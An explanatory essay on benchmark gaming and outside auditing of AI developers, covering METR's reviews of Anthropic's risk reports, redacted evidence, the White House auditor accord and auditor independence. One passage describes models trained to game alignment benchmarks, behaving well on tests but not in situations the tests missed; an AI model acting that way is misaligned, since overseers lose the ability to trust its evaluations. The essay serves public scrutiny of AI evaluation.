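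Saving transcripts costs a small team little, but documenting all its training data and hiring an auditor may be expensive. Leaderboard operators can take over some of the work, as Terminal-Bench does by running the judge itself. They could also ask for the fullest records only for entries near the top, where an inflated score misleads the most people.

### When a developer would prefer a low score

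Companies usually want their models to score high on tests. Some safety rules give them a reason to prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score would oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

A company can get a low score on a safety test without falsifying anything, because the choices that raise a launch score can also be made to lower a safety score. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts at each task. It will pass 40% of the tasks with one try each and 78% with three. If the company's duties change at a threshold of 50%, they depend on how many tries it allows. An auditor should therefore compare the harness, time limits and number of attempts in the safety test with those used for the launch scores. If the model got more help in the launch tests, the company should have to explain why.

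Other safety tests check how a model behaves, and the developer again wants a high score on them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is the same problem as training on the test task, but it may be harder to notice than faulty code, which a programmer soon discovers, because a model that has learned only to pass a safety test may behave well until it meets a situation the test didn't cover.

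Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, doubts that formal auditing should come first. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

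### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its sabotage risk report with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, from February, on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

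METR then got much deeper access. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and benchmark scores of internal models.

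An auditor looking for selective reporting would want those internal scores. To detect training toward a test, an auditor would also need the training data and the RL tasks themselves, which the list doesn't mention. But METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and wasn't auditing the company's advertised scores. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

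Benchmark gaming also complicated the measurement of AI progress. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, METR found that scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Checking the second explanation properly would require training records from both Anthropic and its competitors.

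Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. These are better terms than Epoch AI first had for FrontierMath, when it couldn't disclose OpenAI's role. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

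The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

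The public wording was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97 but left out how close the estimate was. That matters because companies tie safety measures to such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is why an auditor should see the unredacted version of a report, including its margins of error, though none of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

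### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to bring in outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). They accepted the accord in September 2026 and agreed on dates in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | Commitment |
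|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

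The accord calls for the companies to hire an auditor by the end of the year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The commitments are also voluntary. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord doesn't appear to cover the scores in launch tables. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the external auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work. Those controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) also describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety". An auditor might therefore notice that a company had tested dangerous abilities too weakly,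 but would have no duty to ask how many versions of Heron its maker tried before publishing a DeskTest score.

Consumer law may also apply when a company advertises a score from a narrow field as if it were general. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and alleged that the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing. It treated the advertised figure as deceptive, and the settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

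A launch table is a harder case because its figures are usually true for the named benchmark and the settings used. Buyers are misled by the ability they infer from those figures. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that an advertisement is deceptive, but it would have to prove that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A hidden change of model or harness would probably be easier to challenge on these grounds than heavy training on similar tasks.

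### Auditors' independence

The accord requires independent auditors without defining independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to assess them. It could also accept a scope so narrow that a favourable report means little. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they didn't examine, and warns that the process must remain affordable for smaller developers. Although Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, the accord does have these gaps.

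An auditor that takes no payment from a company can still depend on it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models and needed the company's permission to be there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

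Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access" and named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under review. Having several evaluators makes Anthropic less reliant on any one group's judgement, but it still chooses all of them.

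METR's record is some evidence against Gyges's view. METR published its harsh verdict on the February report in May, and Anthropic gave it more access three months later. In November, METR publicly disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. However, a company that dislikes such findings can choose a gentler evaluator next time without breaking its promise under the current accord.
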